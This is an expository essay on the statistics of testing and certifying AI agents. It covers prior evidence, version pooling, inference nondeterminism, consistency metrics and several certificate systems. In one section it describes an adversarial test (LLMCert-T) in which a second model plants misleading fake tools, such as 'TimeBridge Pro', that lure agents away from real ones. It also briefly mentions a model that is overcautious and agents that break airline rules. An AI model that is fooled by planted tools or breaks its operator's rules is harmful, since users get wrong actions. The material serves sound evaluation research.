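In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) calls one of Kalra and Paddock's estimates, 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles, "just silly". Jones calculates that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would take 14 years. This is a fair objection to the fleet size Kalra and Paddock assumed, but a fleet of 100,000 cars would be carrying the public, so a certifier deciding whether to allow deployment would not yet have those miles as evidence.

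One way around this is to certify in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that an aircraft certifier initially needs confidence only in a small fleet's first six months or so of operation. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence that a larger fleet can operate safely for the next six. A certifier could do the same with agents by limiting the number of customers or the value of the bookings at first.

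### What prior evidence can add

Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats the miles driven as the only evidence. Developers would have other reasons to think a car safe before putting it on the road, and a Bayesian calculation can include them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask an assessor for only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. For everything the assessor has not specified, they assume the least favourable case consistent with that belief.

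With that belief, the car needs only 69 million miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence instead of 90%, the car needs 476 million miles, well above the 275 million in the RAND calculation.

The difference is easiest to explain in odds, where 95% confidence is 19 to 1. An assessor who begins at 9 to 1 needs the miles to improve the odds only about twofold, while one who begins at 1 to 9 needs a 171-fold improvement. In the favourable case the miles add little evidence, since a car exactly as deadly as a human driver would have a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a death.

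The argument depends on whether the prior confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety systems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Littlewood and Strigini are more sceptical, arguing that software developers have often made strong claims for their methods with little evidence, and that a good record on earlier products supports only a modest claim about the next one. For the dock agent, a separate program that blocks overlapping bookings would be a good reason for high prior confidence that double-booking won't occur, but it wouldn't help show whether the agent gives up convenient slots too readily.

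### Pooling software versions

Waymo's total also combines miles driven by different versions of its product. Koopman points out that every software update, perhaps every week, could invalidate the earlier experience. A frequently updated car could never reach 275 million miles if the count restarted with each update, but counting every mile in full could credit a bad update with the record of the good software it replaced.

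Zhao and colleagues take a middle course, calculating how many miles the new version needs from the assessor's confidence that it is no worse than the old one. If the assessor is certain of this when the old version has just completed its 69 million miles, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch because the assessor had the strong prior belief about the old version's safety, but knows the new one only by comparison with it.

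The same formula also works for an agent with a less strict target. Suppose a laboratory wants 95% confidence that the dock agent fails less than 1% of the time, and before testing is 90% confident that the agent fails no more than once in 10,000 trials. The laboratory must run the first version through 76 trials without a failure. For an updated version, it then needs no further trials if it is certain that the update is no worse than the first version, 20 failure-free trials if it is 99% confident of this, and 192 if it is 80% confident.

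Old evidence may be worth even less under other assumptions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving with its software unchanged. In their example, where the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. More winter driving helps less and less. They leave changes to the software for future work.

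When software fails a test and its developers fix the fault, it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record, and assume the fix changed nothing, than to discard the record and start again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes this 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright.

A certifier can therefore pool results across versions, as long as it states how confident it is that each change did no harm and can defend that figure. That might be possible when a retailer corrects the dock's opening hours in the agent's instructions. It is much harder when a provider replaces the language model, since nobody outside the provider may know what changed. If the provider replaces the model without notice, the certifier will keep pooling old and new results without knowing that the model changed.

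## Experiments that repeat or reword the same task

An agent's test results can change even when nobody has updated any part of it. Researchers have measured this by giving agents the same task several times and then rewording it. Engineers can now remove much of the variation between identical runs, though this makes the agent somewhat slower, but they have no comparable way to make an agent respond consistently to different wordings of the same task.

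### Sampling and rounding

Much of the variation is deliberate. At any temperature above zero, the software draws each token at random, using a pseudo-random number generator whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting number, the seed. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain that the software will draw the same token again if the model, the text so far, the settings, the state of the generator and the arithmetic are all the same.

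The arithmetic is the hardest of these to hold constant. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He, gives an extreme case. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In another example from the article, adding the same eight numbers in thousands of shuffled orders produced 102 different totals.

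These differences are usually tiny, and they matter most when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Suppose the next token in the dock agent's reply will be either "accept" or "propose". For simplicity, suppose also that the computer keeps three significant digits. (A common 16-bit format for running models keeps between two and three.) "Propose" has a score of 10.1. The score for "accept" is the sum of 10.0 and five contributions of 0.04, which should be 10.2.

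If the computer starts with 10.0 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each addition gives 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0, so "accept" scores 10.0 and loses. If it adds the small numbers together first, it gets 0.20 and then 10.2, so "accept" wins. At temperature zero, the agent therefore proposes another slot with the first order of addition and accepts with the second. At a temperature of 1, switching from the first order to the second raises the chance of accepting from 47.5% to 52.5%.

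From there, the agent in one run opens the calendar to find a slot it can propose, while in the other run it writes an acceptance and double-books the dock.

### Shared batches and cached prefixes

Thinking Machines Lab shows that differences in when parallel calculations finish on a graphics chip are mostly not why the order of addition changes in language models, although this is a popular explanation. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gave exactly the same result every time.

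The same request can produce different outputs mainly because the server processes it in a batch with other people's requests. The server's software decides how to split up the sums partly according to the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The same set of requests in the same batches produces the same outputs, but each user controls only one of those requests.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's place of birth, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and eight "New York City". Both are correct, but in an agent's run the two nearly tied options could just as easily be accepting a slot and refusing it.

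Caching is another cause, and it matters especially for agents. An agent sends its whole history to the model at every step, so servers save time by storing their calculations for the opening part of the text, called the prefix, and reusing them. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports running 80 multi-step tool-use episodes at temperature zero, with requests sent one at a time so that batches could not vary. With prefix reuse off, repeated runs matched in every token in all ten configurations of model, number format and serving software. Turning it on changed the course of 36% to 91% of episodes, depending on the configuration, usually within the first few requests.

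Runs with caching on did not always match each other either. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, has a second cache that stores whole conversations and is on by default. In one configuration with this cache on, 31 of the 80 episodes came out differently the second time, compared with one when it was off. When the experimenters restored the cache to the same state before each run, the outputs repeated exactly.

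Under the ISO/IEC framework, each test should be able to start from an idle state. To test an agent this way, a laboratory would have to clear both the agent's memory and the server's caches, then check that the clearing had worked. The experimenters found that the command for erasing the cache reported success but left the stored data in place.

In a separate test on school mathematics problems, caching made some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, with no detectable net change in accuracy. Ordinary sampling can also change individual answers with little effect on overall accuracy. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.7, one 8-billion-parameter Llama model was consistent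 on only 62% of the questions, but its overall accuracy had a standard deviation of just 0.4 percentage points across the ten repeats.

Those were older and smaller models, and the three larger ones in the study were consistent on 87% to 99% of questions. Still, a laboratory that compared only total scores could think its tests were repeatable when many individual verdicts were not. This is a particular problem for protocol-style certification, where errors that cancel out in the total don't help because every case must pass.

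### Where a run is most likely to change

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran exam questions through four open-weight models, 50 times each in changing batches and on four kinds of chip. They recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%.

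The variation was largest for tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding disturbed the underlying scores by similar amounts whatever the probability, but the formula that turns scores into probabilities flattens out near 0 and 1. With two candidate tokens, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their scores changes the probability $p$ of either one by about

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

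If $\delta$ is 0.1, the probability moves by 2.5 percentage points when $p$ is 0.5, by 1.6 points when it is 0.2 or 0.8, and by only 0.1 points when it is 0.99. An agent is therefore most exposed at the steps where its model gives the likeliest tokens middling probabilities. Fu and colleagues suggest that a tester might estimate this exposure from a single run by counting the tokens that had such probabilities, though they have not tried this on agents.

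In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a very small model on the same texts alone and in a batch of 32, using 16-bit arithmetic. The model's top choice of token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always at a near-tie. If the changes were independent, half of all answers 365 tokens long would contain at least one.

The variation also depended on the length of the text. In one series of measurements, 512-token texts gave identical results at every batch size tried, but 384-token texts did not. A laboratory that tested only 512-token prompts would have found no variation.

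### What batch-invariant serving repairs

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, when several processors share a sum of 1,000 items, the software always splits it into three blocks of 256 and one of 232. Normally, it would choose the number of blocks based on how many processors would otherwise be idle.

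With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. However, a test job that had taken 26 seconds took 55 seconds with the first version of the kernels and 42 seconds with an improved one.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version built into the open-source serving program SGLang. This deterministic mode slowed the server by 34% on average. In one test, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and a single output in deterministic mode. The deterministic mode also accepts a seed, so a tester can exactly repeat a run that used random sampling. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. At the time, it did not work with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

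Batch-invariant kernels must also keep the order fixed when part of the text comes from a cache. According to *Same Request, Different Answer*, SGLang's deterministic mode does this with two of the three sets of attention kernels it supports. The versions of llama.cpp and vLLM in that experiment had no deterministic mode.

A simpler remedy is to use 32-bit arithmetic, which makes the rounding errors far smaller. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changed tokens in 32,640 steps with it, though it took roughly twice the memory and computing. They also tried training models to avoid near-ties, which cut the number of changed tokens by 35% but lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

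These measures make only the model's output repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed cannot keep a webpage or database row from changing, or prevent a timeout. A tester can record the tools' responses and replay them, which makes the test repeatable but leaves out the changing conditions the agent will meet in use.

### Fifteen models on repeated and reworded tasks

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whole agents on two benchmarks. The agents used 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. GAIA consists of questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. They used the 165 questions in its validation set. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Rabanser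 and colleagues used only the 26 airline tasks that earlier checking had found free of errors.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The temperature was zero except for reasoning models, which don't let users set it and ran on their providers' defaults. Some of their variation may therefore come from deliberate sampling. The GAIA agents also used the live web, which can change between runs.

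The experimenters then made the tasks harder in three ways. They had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In another set of runs, they injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of calls. In a third, they changed date formats and the names of data fields.

To measure whether repeated runs agreed, Rabanser and colleagues defined outcome consistency. If a share $p$ of the runs at a task succeeded, the task scores $(2p-1)^2$, and the agent's outcome consistency is its average score over all the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The formula compares the variance of a pass/fail result, $p(1-p)$, with the largest value it can have, which is 1/4:

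$$1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{1/4} = (2p-1)^2$$

An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent, so the consistency score only makes sense alongside the success rate. Running each task only five times also makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but would average 0.2, because five runs often give lopsided results by chance.

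Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models may vary more because they have more ways of solving a problem. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in a different order between runs, and on GAIA the amount of computation they used also varied widely.

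Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. Robustness is the success rate under disruption divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. Predictability measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but the reliability score improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

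Some parts of reliability improved more than others. Recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they would get wrong. Safety, which was scored separately, also improved, with recent models breaking fewer of the airline's rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Another language model judged these violations, which adds some uncertainty.

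### Rewordings and technical faults

Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to injected faults and changed formats, but rewording the task caused more trouble. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, while several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think the results differ because an airline request leads to a narrow set of possible actions however the customer words it. On the open web, a slightly different reading can start a different search, and later steps build on the misunderstanding. The dock agent falls between these cases because it can send only three types of message but has to interpret a free-text note.

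The comparison between rewordings and faults is not clear-cut, because agents may never have seen most of the injected faults. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues give, the software that injects a fault then retries the call itself, up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only about one time in ten ($0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.105$). If the experiments followed the pseudocode, agents saw an error on about 2% of calls instead of 20%, while they saw every reworded task.

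Some rewordings may also have changed the task. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. A rewording names both France and Paris, which would make the question easier. That cannot explain a fall in accuracy, but a rewording that dropped a detail could. The results are good evidence that wording matters on open-ended tasks, but weaker evidence that it matters more than technical faults.

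The study covers two benchmarks, with one scaffold (the control software around the model) for each. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other scaffolds could give quite different results. For instance, an agent whose scaffold checked the dock calendar before every acceptance might avoid double-booking far more consistently than the model would alone. They also warn that testing at a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in use, since developers sometimes need a higher temperature to get the best accuracy.

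### Succeeding every time

A buyer may find pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ runs at a task, easier to interpret. Rabanser and colleagues credit this measure to τ-bench. If every run succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass^k is $p^k$, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight of eight runs.

The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs, and for the same agent it is almost 100%. It is useful when somebody can check several attempts and keep the best one, as with code. It is not much use for the dock, because a later success doesn't undo an earlier double-booking.

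The 43% assumes that all tasks are equally hard for the agent. If they are not, the tester has to calculate $p^k$ for each task and then take the average. Three agents with the same 90% success rate can have very different records:

| Success rate on each task | Chance of eight successes in a row | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 43% | 0.64 |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 58% | 0.68 |
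| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the other | 90% | 1.00 |

The agent in the bottom row is the easiest to manage if somebody can work out what its failures have in common. If it fails only when the note contains a condition, the retailer can send those bookings to a person. That wouldn't work for the agent in the top row, because it could fail on any task.

Estimating pass^k takes at least $k$ runs per task, unless the tester is willing to assume how success rates vary between tasks. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeeded, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

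$$\binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, both runs succeed in six of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. The five runs in Rabanser and colleagues' experiment are too few to estimate pass^8 this way.

### Would determinism rescue the fixed test suite?

If a laboratory used batch-invariant serving, set the temperature to zero and froze the calendar and the agent's memory, every test would give the same verdict each time, and outcome consistency would be 1. This would restore repeatability, the first assumption behind a protocol certificate. Huo and colleagues say that developers often cannot tell a real defect from bad luck. In this laboratory they could, by replaying a failure exactly, changing one thing and seeing whether the failure went away.

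However, making the arithmetic repeatable would not remove the fault. Suppose near-ties had been causing the dock agent to double-book in one run out of twenty. Each near-tie would now resolve the same way every time for a given text, but a different date, order number or wording would change the sums and might reverse the outcome. Instead of failing one time in twenty on any request, the agent could fail every time on one request in twenty.

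A suite with one wording for each requirement would still have a 95% chance of missing this fault, and rerunning the test would no longer help. Any supplier who used an affected wording would get the same double-booking every time. Even when an agent is deterministic, a test of one wording isn't good evidence about the other wordings in the way that a test of one ping payload is good evidence about other payloads.

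Thinking Machines Lab notes that even with this guarantee, a different chip or software version can give a different result, so the certificate would cover only customers with the same set-up as the testing laboratory.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic inference makes evaluation worse. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and testing only one hides the rest. In their experiments, models that looked perfectly reliable on the standard prompts often failed on paraphrased or reordered ones. Rare but dangerous outputs appeared only when the researchers took many samples and varied the prompts.

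Joshi and colleagues also defend variability as useful in itself. For example, a method called self-consistency runs a model on the same problem several times and takes the most common answer, which requires the attempts to differ. The researchers would prefer developers to aim for a stable distribution of outputs, or for answers whose meaning stays the same, before aiming for identical text.

This is a strong argument against judging an agent by one answer to each prompt, but a weaker one against batch-invariant arithmetic, which is compatible with random sampling. In LMSYS's version, the same seed always gives the same answer, and different seeds can give different answers. A laboratory could therefore test an agent on hundreds of wordings with a new seed each time, estimate its overall success rate, and keep the seeds to replay any failure. Such a statistical test would not need a fixed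 list of cases.

Rabanser and colleagues also recommend using benchmarks that generate new variants of a task rather than fixed test sets. They accept that consistency is not always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use. Similarly, a certifier has no reason to mark down a dock agent for proposing a different free slot on each run.

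## Statistical certificates built for AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have built several systems that issue statistical certificates for agents. Each certificate bounds a success rate over a declared test distribution. The systems mostly use standard intervals and Wald's sequential test, so they differ mainly in what they sample and what they count as a success.

### AgentAssay: one request, many runs

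Bhardwaj's AgentAssay, released in March 2026, certifies that an agent passes a test scenario at a required rate. It runs the scenario many times and computes a 95% interval for the pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Suppose the required rate is 85% and an agent passes 90% of its trials. The lower end of the interval is about 79% after 50 trials and 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 trials it is just above 85%, and the agent passes.

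Each scenario contains a single fixed input, so the test distribution consists of repeated runs of one request. A pass covers only the agent's random variation on that wording. A developer can cover more wordings only by writing more scenarios, and AgentAssay passes a suite only if every scenario passes.

Bhardwaj tried the framework on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 7,605 trials across online shopping, customer support and coding. Sequential testing stopped after 22 trials instead of 100, or 78% fewer. But every agent in that comparison passed every trial, so 22 was the fewest trials in which any agent could have passed the test. By Wald's approximation, an agent with a true pass rate of 90% would need about 54 trials on average to be distinguished from one with 80%. The comparison also included no worse agent, so it didn't test whether the method would catch one.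 Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately introduced faults are in preparation.

A second method in AgentAssay did detect changes in behaviour, 86% of the time, although the pass rates were identical. It reduces each run to numbers describing features such as the tools used, the number of steps and the length of the answer, then checks whether the averages have shifted. A shift is a reason to look at an agent again but not evidence of a fault, because a dock agent that started writing longer notes could trigger the check while still booking as well as before.

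Repeated runs can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that checking 50 scenarios with 100 trials each would cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 a run. But the paper's own 7,605 trials cost $227 in total, or about three cents each, and another of its examples assumes 15 cents a run, which would bring the same check to $750. One hundred trials per scenario may also be too few. To detect a ten-point drop in pass rate, Bhardwaj's formula gives about 100 trials for an agent that passes 95% of the time, but 190 for one that passes 90%. AgentAssay can analyse stored records of earlier runs for free, but a new version of an agent has no earlier runs.

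### Lumos: a test distribution written as a program

A certificate that covers more than one request needs a rule for generating requests. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language for writing such rules. A Lumos program picks random items from a graph of related items, builds a prompt from them, sends it to the model and records whether the answer was right. It repeats this a set number of times and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval from the results.

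One program tests whether a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can recognize when a car should brake in the rain. The program puts either a barrier or nothing ahead of the car, has a driving simulator draw the scene, and prompts the model to answer whether the car needs to stop. Because the program chose the scene, it already has the right answer. The same method would suit the dock agent, since a program that generated the calendar would have a record of which slots were free.

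Chaudhary and colleagues wrote six specifications of this kind and drew 200 samples for each. These are the 95% intervals for the share of correct answers from two models, each with about seven billion parameters:

| Question | Llava, clear | Llava, hard rain | Qwen2-VL, clear | Qwen2-VL, hard rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | 89–96% | 50–62% | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Does the car need to stop? | 19–30% | 58–71% | 49–61% | 79–90% |
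| Does a building block the route? | 58–73% | 48–63% | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Rain made Qwen2-VL far worse at right turns and considerably better at braking. On right turns, it was correct 83% of the time in clear weather and 6% in rain. A single certificate for right turns would therefore depend on how often the program generates rainy scenes. The overall rate would be about 45% if half the scenes were rainy and 75% if a tenth were.

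The scoring rule would also have given 100% to a model that answered yes to everything, because a right turn was always possible in these scenes. In the rain example that Chaudhary and colleagues show, Qwen2-VL was overcautious, advising against the turn because visibility was poor, yet they describe its result in the rain as a critical safety risk.

Writing the distribution as a program at least lets other people read it, rerun it and object to it. This need not take much labour, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote correct programs for all the paper's specifications from plain-English descriptions, although the researchers had to refine some descriptions up to three times.

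The statistics are valid only if both the agent and the tools and judges that a program calls keep no memory between runs and do not change during the test. If the agent remembered earlier bookings, or its model were updated halfway through, the interval would be unreliable.

### LLMCert-T: tools from a hostile publisher

In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) built an adversarial test distribution. Their system, LLMCert-T, tests whether an agent still picks a suitable tool when outsiders can add tools to the list, as they can in many public registries.

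The agent has 300 tools to choose from. Search software narrows them to ten, and a language model chooses one based on the names and descriptions. In each of ten rounds, a second language model adds five misleading tools after seeing which tool the agent chose in the previous round. Ordinary code then makes the fakes more tempting, for example by labelling them as official or as the latest version. In one case, the agent chose a fake called TimeBridge Pro over a real booking tool in nine rounds out of ten.

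A trial counts as a success only if the agent chooses a suitable tool in all ten rounds. From 1,000 trials, Yeon and colleagues certified with 95% confidence that the success rate was at most about 20%, both when the fakes posed as better alternatives and when near-copies crowded out the real tool. The upper limit was about 65% when the fakes asked for administrator privileges that the user didn't have.

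Without fakes, the lower limits for the four models tested were 69% to 75%. Those figures are for a single choice, so comparing them with the ten-round results exaggerates the harm. A fairer comparison uses one round, where fakes posing as better alternatives cut the upper limit from 81% to 50%. The models were also small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the figures cannot be used to predict how today's leading agents would perform.

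### Many attempts at few tasks

All three systems assume independent trials, but runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured the damage in a related certificate, for a language model that judges agents' runs. The judge scores each run, software rejects the lowest-scoring runs, and people review the rest. The certificate guarantees, with 95% confidence, that at most a set share of the rejected runs were successful.

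In one collection of web tasks, with 512 runs of 32 tasks, the correlation between runs of the same task was 0.80. If $n$ runs are spread over tasks with $m$ runs each, and the correlation is $\rho$, they contain about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. Here that is $512/13$, or about 39. A certificate that treated all 512 as independent let the software reject 98% of them, with an error budget of 20%. Gan and colleagues then redrew the tasks at random many times and recalculated the error. It exceeded the budget in 17.5% of the redraws, against a promised 5%. (A 20% budget was also lenient for these tasks. Only 16% of the runs had succeeded, so software that rejected everything would have met it.)

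In this case, the worst found, the error exceeded its 10% budget in 6.9% of redraws. Ordinary certificates passed the same check on less correlated collections, and they did not fail in simulations of the web tasks either.

Gan and colleagues address this by resampling whole tasks before issuing the certificate. The software draws 32 tasks at random from the original 32, with repeats allowed, keeps every run of each one, and recalculates the error. It does this many times and issues the certificate only if the error stays within budget in nearly all redraws. In simulations with 20 or more tasks, these certificates were wrong at most 1% of the time and covered almost as many runs as the ordinary ones.

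Methods with an exact guarantee, such as keeping only one run per task, certified nothing on any of the seven collections because they need more tasks than most tests have. The software tries 40 possible cut-offs for the judge's score, and once the calculation corrects for this, even 32 tasks without an error leave an upper limit of about 19% on the error rate.

Resampling cannot produce a failure that the sample doesn't contain, so a perfect score can hide a high failure rate. If the dock agent always fails in 12% of situations and never in the rest, there is a 7.8% chance that 20 random tasks include none of the bad situations. Every redraw would then show no failures, and a laboratory would wrongly certify that the failure rate is below 10%. If the laboratory had promised to issue false certificates at most 5% of the time, it would exceed that limit.

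### Small differences

Buyers will often want to know which of two agents is better. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, studied a similar choice between ways for an agent to recover from a mistake, such as retrying or handing over to another agent. Using artificial data with known success rates, they certified a winner only when its observed lead passed a threshold that shrinks as the runs accumulate. With a true lead of 40 percentage points and 128 runs of each option, the method certified the winner 97.9% of the time. With a true lead of 6 points, it did so less than 0.1% of the time, even after 512 runs of each.

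Part of the difficulty is that the method allows for the most variability pass/fail results can have. With three options and a 5% error rate, it requires an observed lead of nearly 14 points after 512 runs. A conventional one-sided test comparing two agents with success rates of 90% and 84% would detect the difference nearly 90% of the time with 512 runs each. That one comparison would still take more than 1,000 runs and cost $5,000 to $15,000 at Bhardwaj's prices for complex runs.

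No amount of testing can certify that two agents are exactly equal, because a tiny difference between them would produce almost the same results. A laboratory could instead certify that a new agent is at most, say, two points worse than the old one.

A certificate that names the best option also doesn't show how well that option works. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna restart 12 failed tasks. Separate sets of runs agreed on the best recovery method 85.4% of the time, but the chosen method succeeded only 1.4% of the time. Agreement was high because every method usually failed, which left them all tied for best.

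### Looking at the results early

A tester who gets an inconclusive verdict may be tempted to run more trials and check again. In Bhardwaj's example, checking the interval at 50, 100 and 200 trials would give a substandard agent three chances to pass.

Wald's sequential test allows for repeated checks, and a bet shows why it works. The tester starts with $1 and bets that the agent's pass rate is above 90%. The money then changes by the same factors as Wald's ratio. If the agent passes exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is

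$$0.90 \times \frac{0.95}{0.90} + 0.10 \times 0.5 = 1$$

so the bet is fair. A fair bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however long the tester plays, and a less reliable agent makes the odds worse. A tester who certifies the agent when the money reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of certifying one with a pass rate of 90% or less.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues include the same protection in their definition of a valid evaluation. The chance of ever certifying an unsafe agent must stay within the limit, even if the evaluator uses earlier results to decide what to test next and when to stop.

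Sequential testing does not correct for correlated runs. If the agent has just passed a task, it will probably pass the same task again, so the bet is no longer fair. The simplest solution is to draw a new task for every trial.

### Stages of a long task

Steps within a run also depend on one another, so Yeon and colleagues count all ten rounds as one trial. Each result then requires a complete run, which becomes impractical when the event of interest is very rare.

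Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' October 2026 paper tests each stage of a task separately, from a prepared starting point. In their four-stage example, ten failures at each stage show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most about a 1 in 16,600 chance of getting through all four stages without a failure. Showing this by running the whole task would take about 61,000 failed runs in a row.

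The risk over many attempts depends on checkpoints, the points where the agent's progress is safe from later failures. If the agent makes $B$ attempts at individual stages, there are $k$ stages with success rates $p_1$ to $p_k$, and the checkpoints divide them into $a$ segments, then

$$P(\text{completes the task}) \le \binom{B-k+a}{a}\, p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k$$

The binomial coefficient counts the possible positions of the final, successful pass through each segment. Suppose there are four stages, each with a 1% success rate, and the agent makes 100 attempts. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is at most about one in a million. One checkpoint halfway raises this limit to about 1 in 21,000, and a checkpoint after every stage raises it to 3.9%. An evaluator who is mistaken about what progress the agent can save could therefore get the limit wrong by a factor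 of 40,000.

The assumption that the tested limits hold whatever happened earlier would be wrong if failures shared a cause. Suppose two safety checks each miss 5% of double-bookings, both because the note is in French. Multiplying the two rates gives a 0.25% chance that both checks miss the same double-booking, but the true figure is 5%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a similar example and cite a 2024 finding by Højmark and colleagues that estimates that combine results from individual stages can understate how often complete runs succeed.

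### Errors by the judge

More trials do not correct a judge's mistakes. If a judge passes a share $s$ of the runs that really succeeded and a share $f$ of those that failed, an agent with a true success rate of $p$ will have a measured rate of

$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

A judge that wrongly fails 7% of successes and wrongly passes 7% of failures would give a perfect agent a score of 93%. A judge that recognises every success but passes half the failures would give an agent that succeeds 90% of the time a score of 95%. More trials narrow the interval around the judge's score, but that interval may not include the agent's true success rate. A laboratory can correct for this if it knows the judge's error rates, but to estimate them it needs people to check a sample of the judge's decisions.

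Yeon and colleagues had people check 200 outcomes, and these reviewers agreed with the automatic judge on 93% of them. Correcting the judge's mistaken passes moved the two lowest limits by at most five percentage points. A shift of that size hardly matters for a claim that an agent succeeds at most 20% of the time, but it is too large for a claim that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time.

Judges' accuracy also varies greatly between kinds of task. In Gan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol qualified to reject 70% of web runs automatically within a 10% error budget, but no runs in a set of tool-use dialogues. On one set of code repairs, every judge did badly because the outcome depended on hidden tests that weren't in the run records. The judges rarely qualified to approve runs without human review, which is the decision a certifier would most like to automate.

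### New partners and adversaries

Better sampling and judging make a certificate more accurate for its declared distribution, but they don't extend it beyond that distribution. Suppose a laboratory tests the dock agent on messages like those from the retailer's current suppliers and certifies that it handles at least 95% of proposals correctly. A new supplier's agent then starts sending a tenth of all proposals. If these are unlike anything in the test, the certificate doesn't cover them, so the guaranteed rate for the whole dock falls to 85.5%, which is 95% of the other nine-tenths.

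The laboratory could sample partners as well as messages, though the number of possible pairings grows quickly. It could also only sample agents that already exist. Next year's agents will run on new models with new instructions, and there is no reason to expect them to behave like a random sample of this year's.

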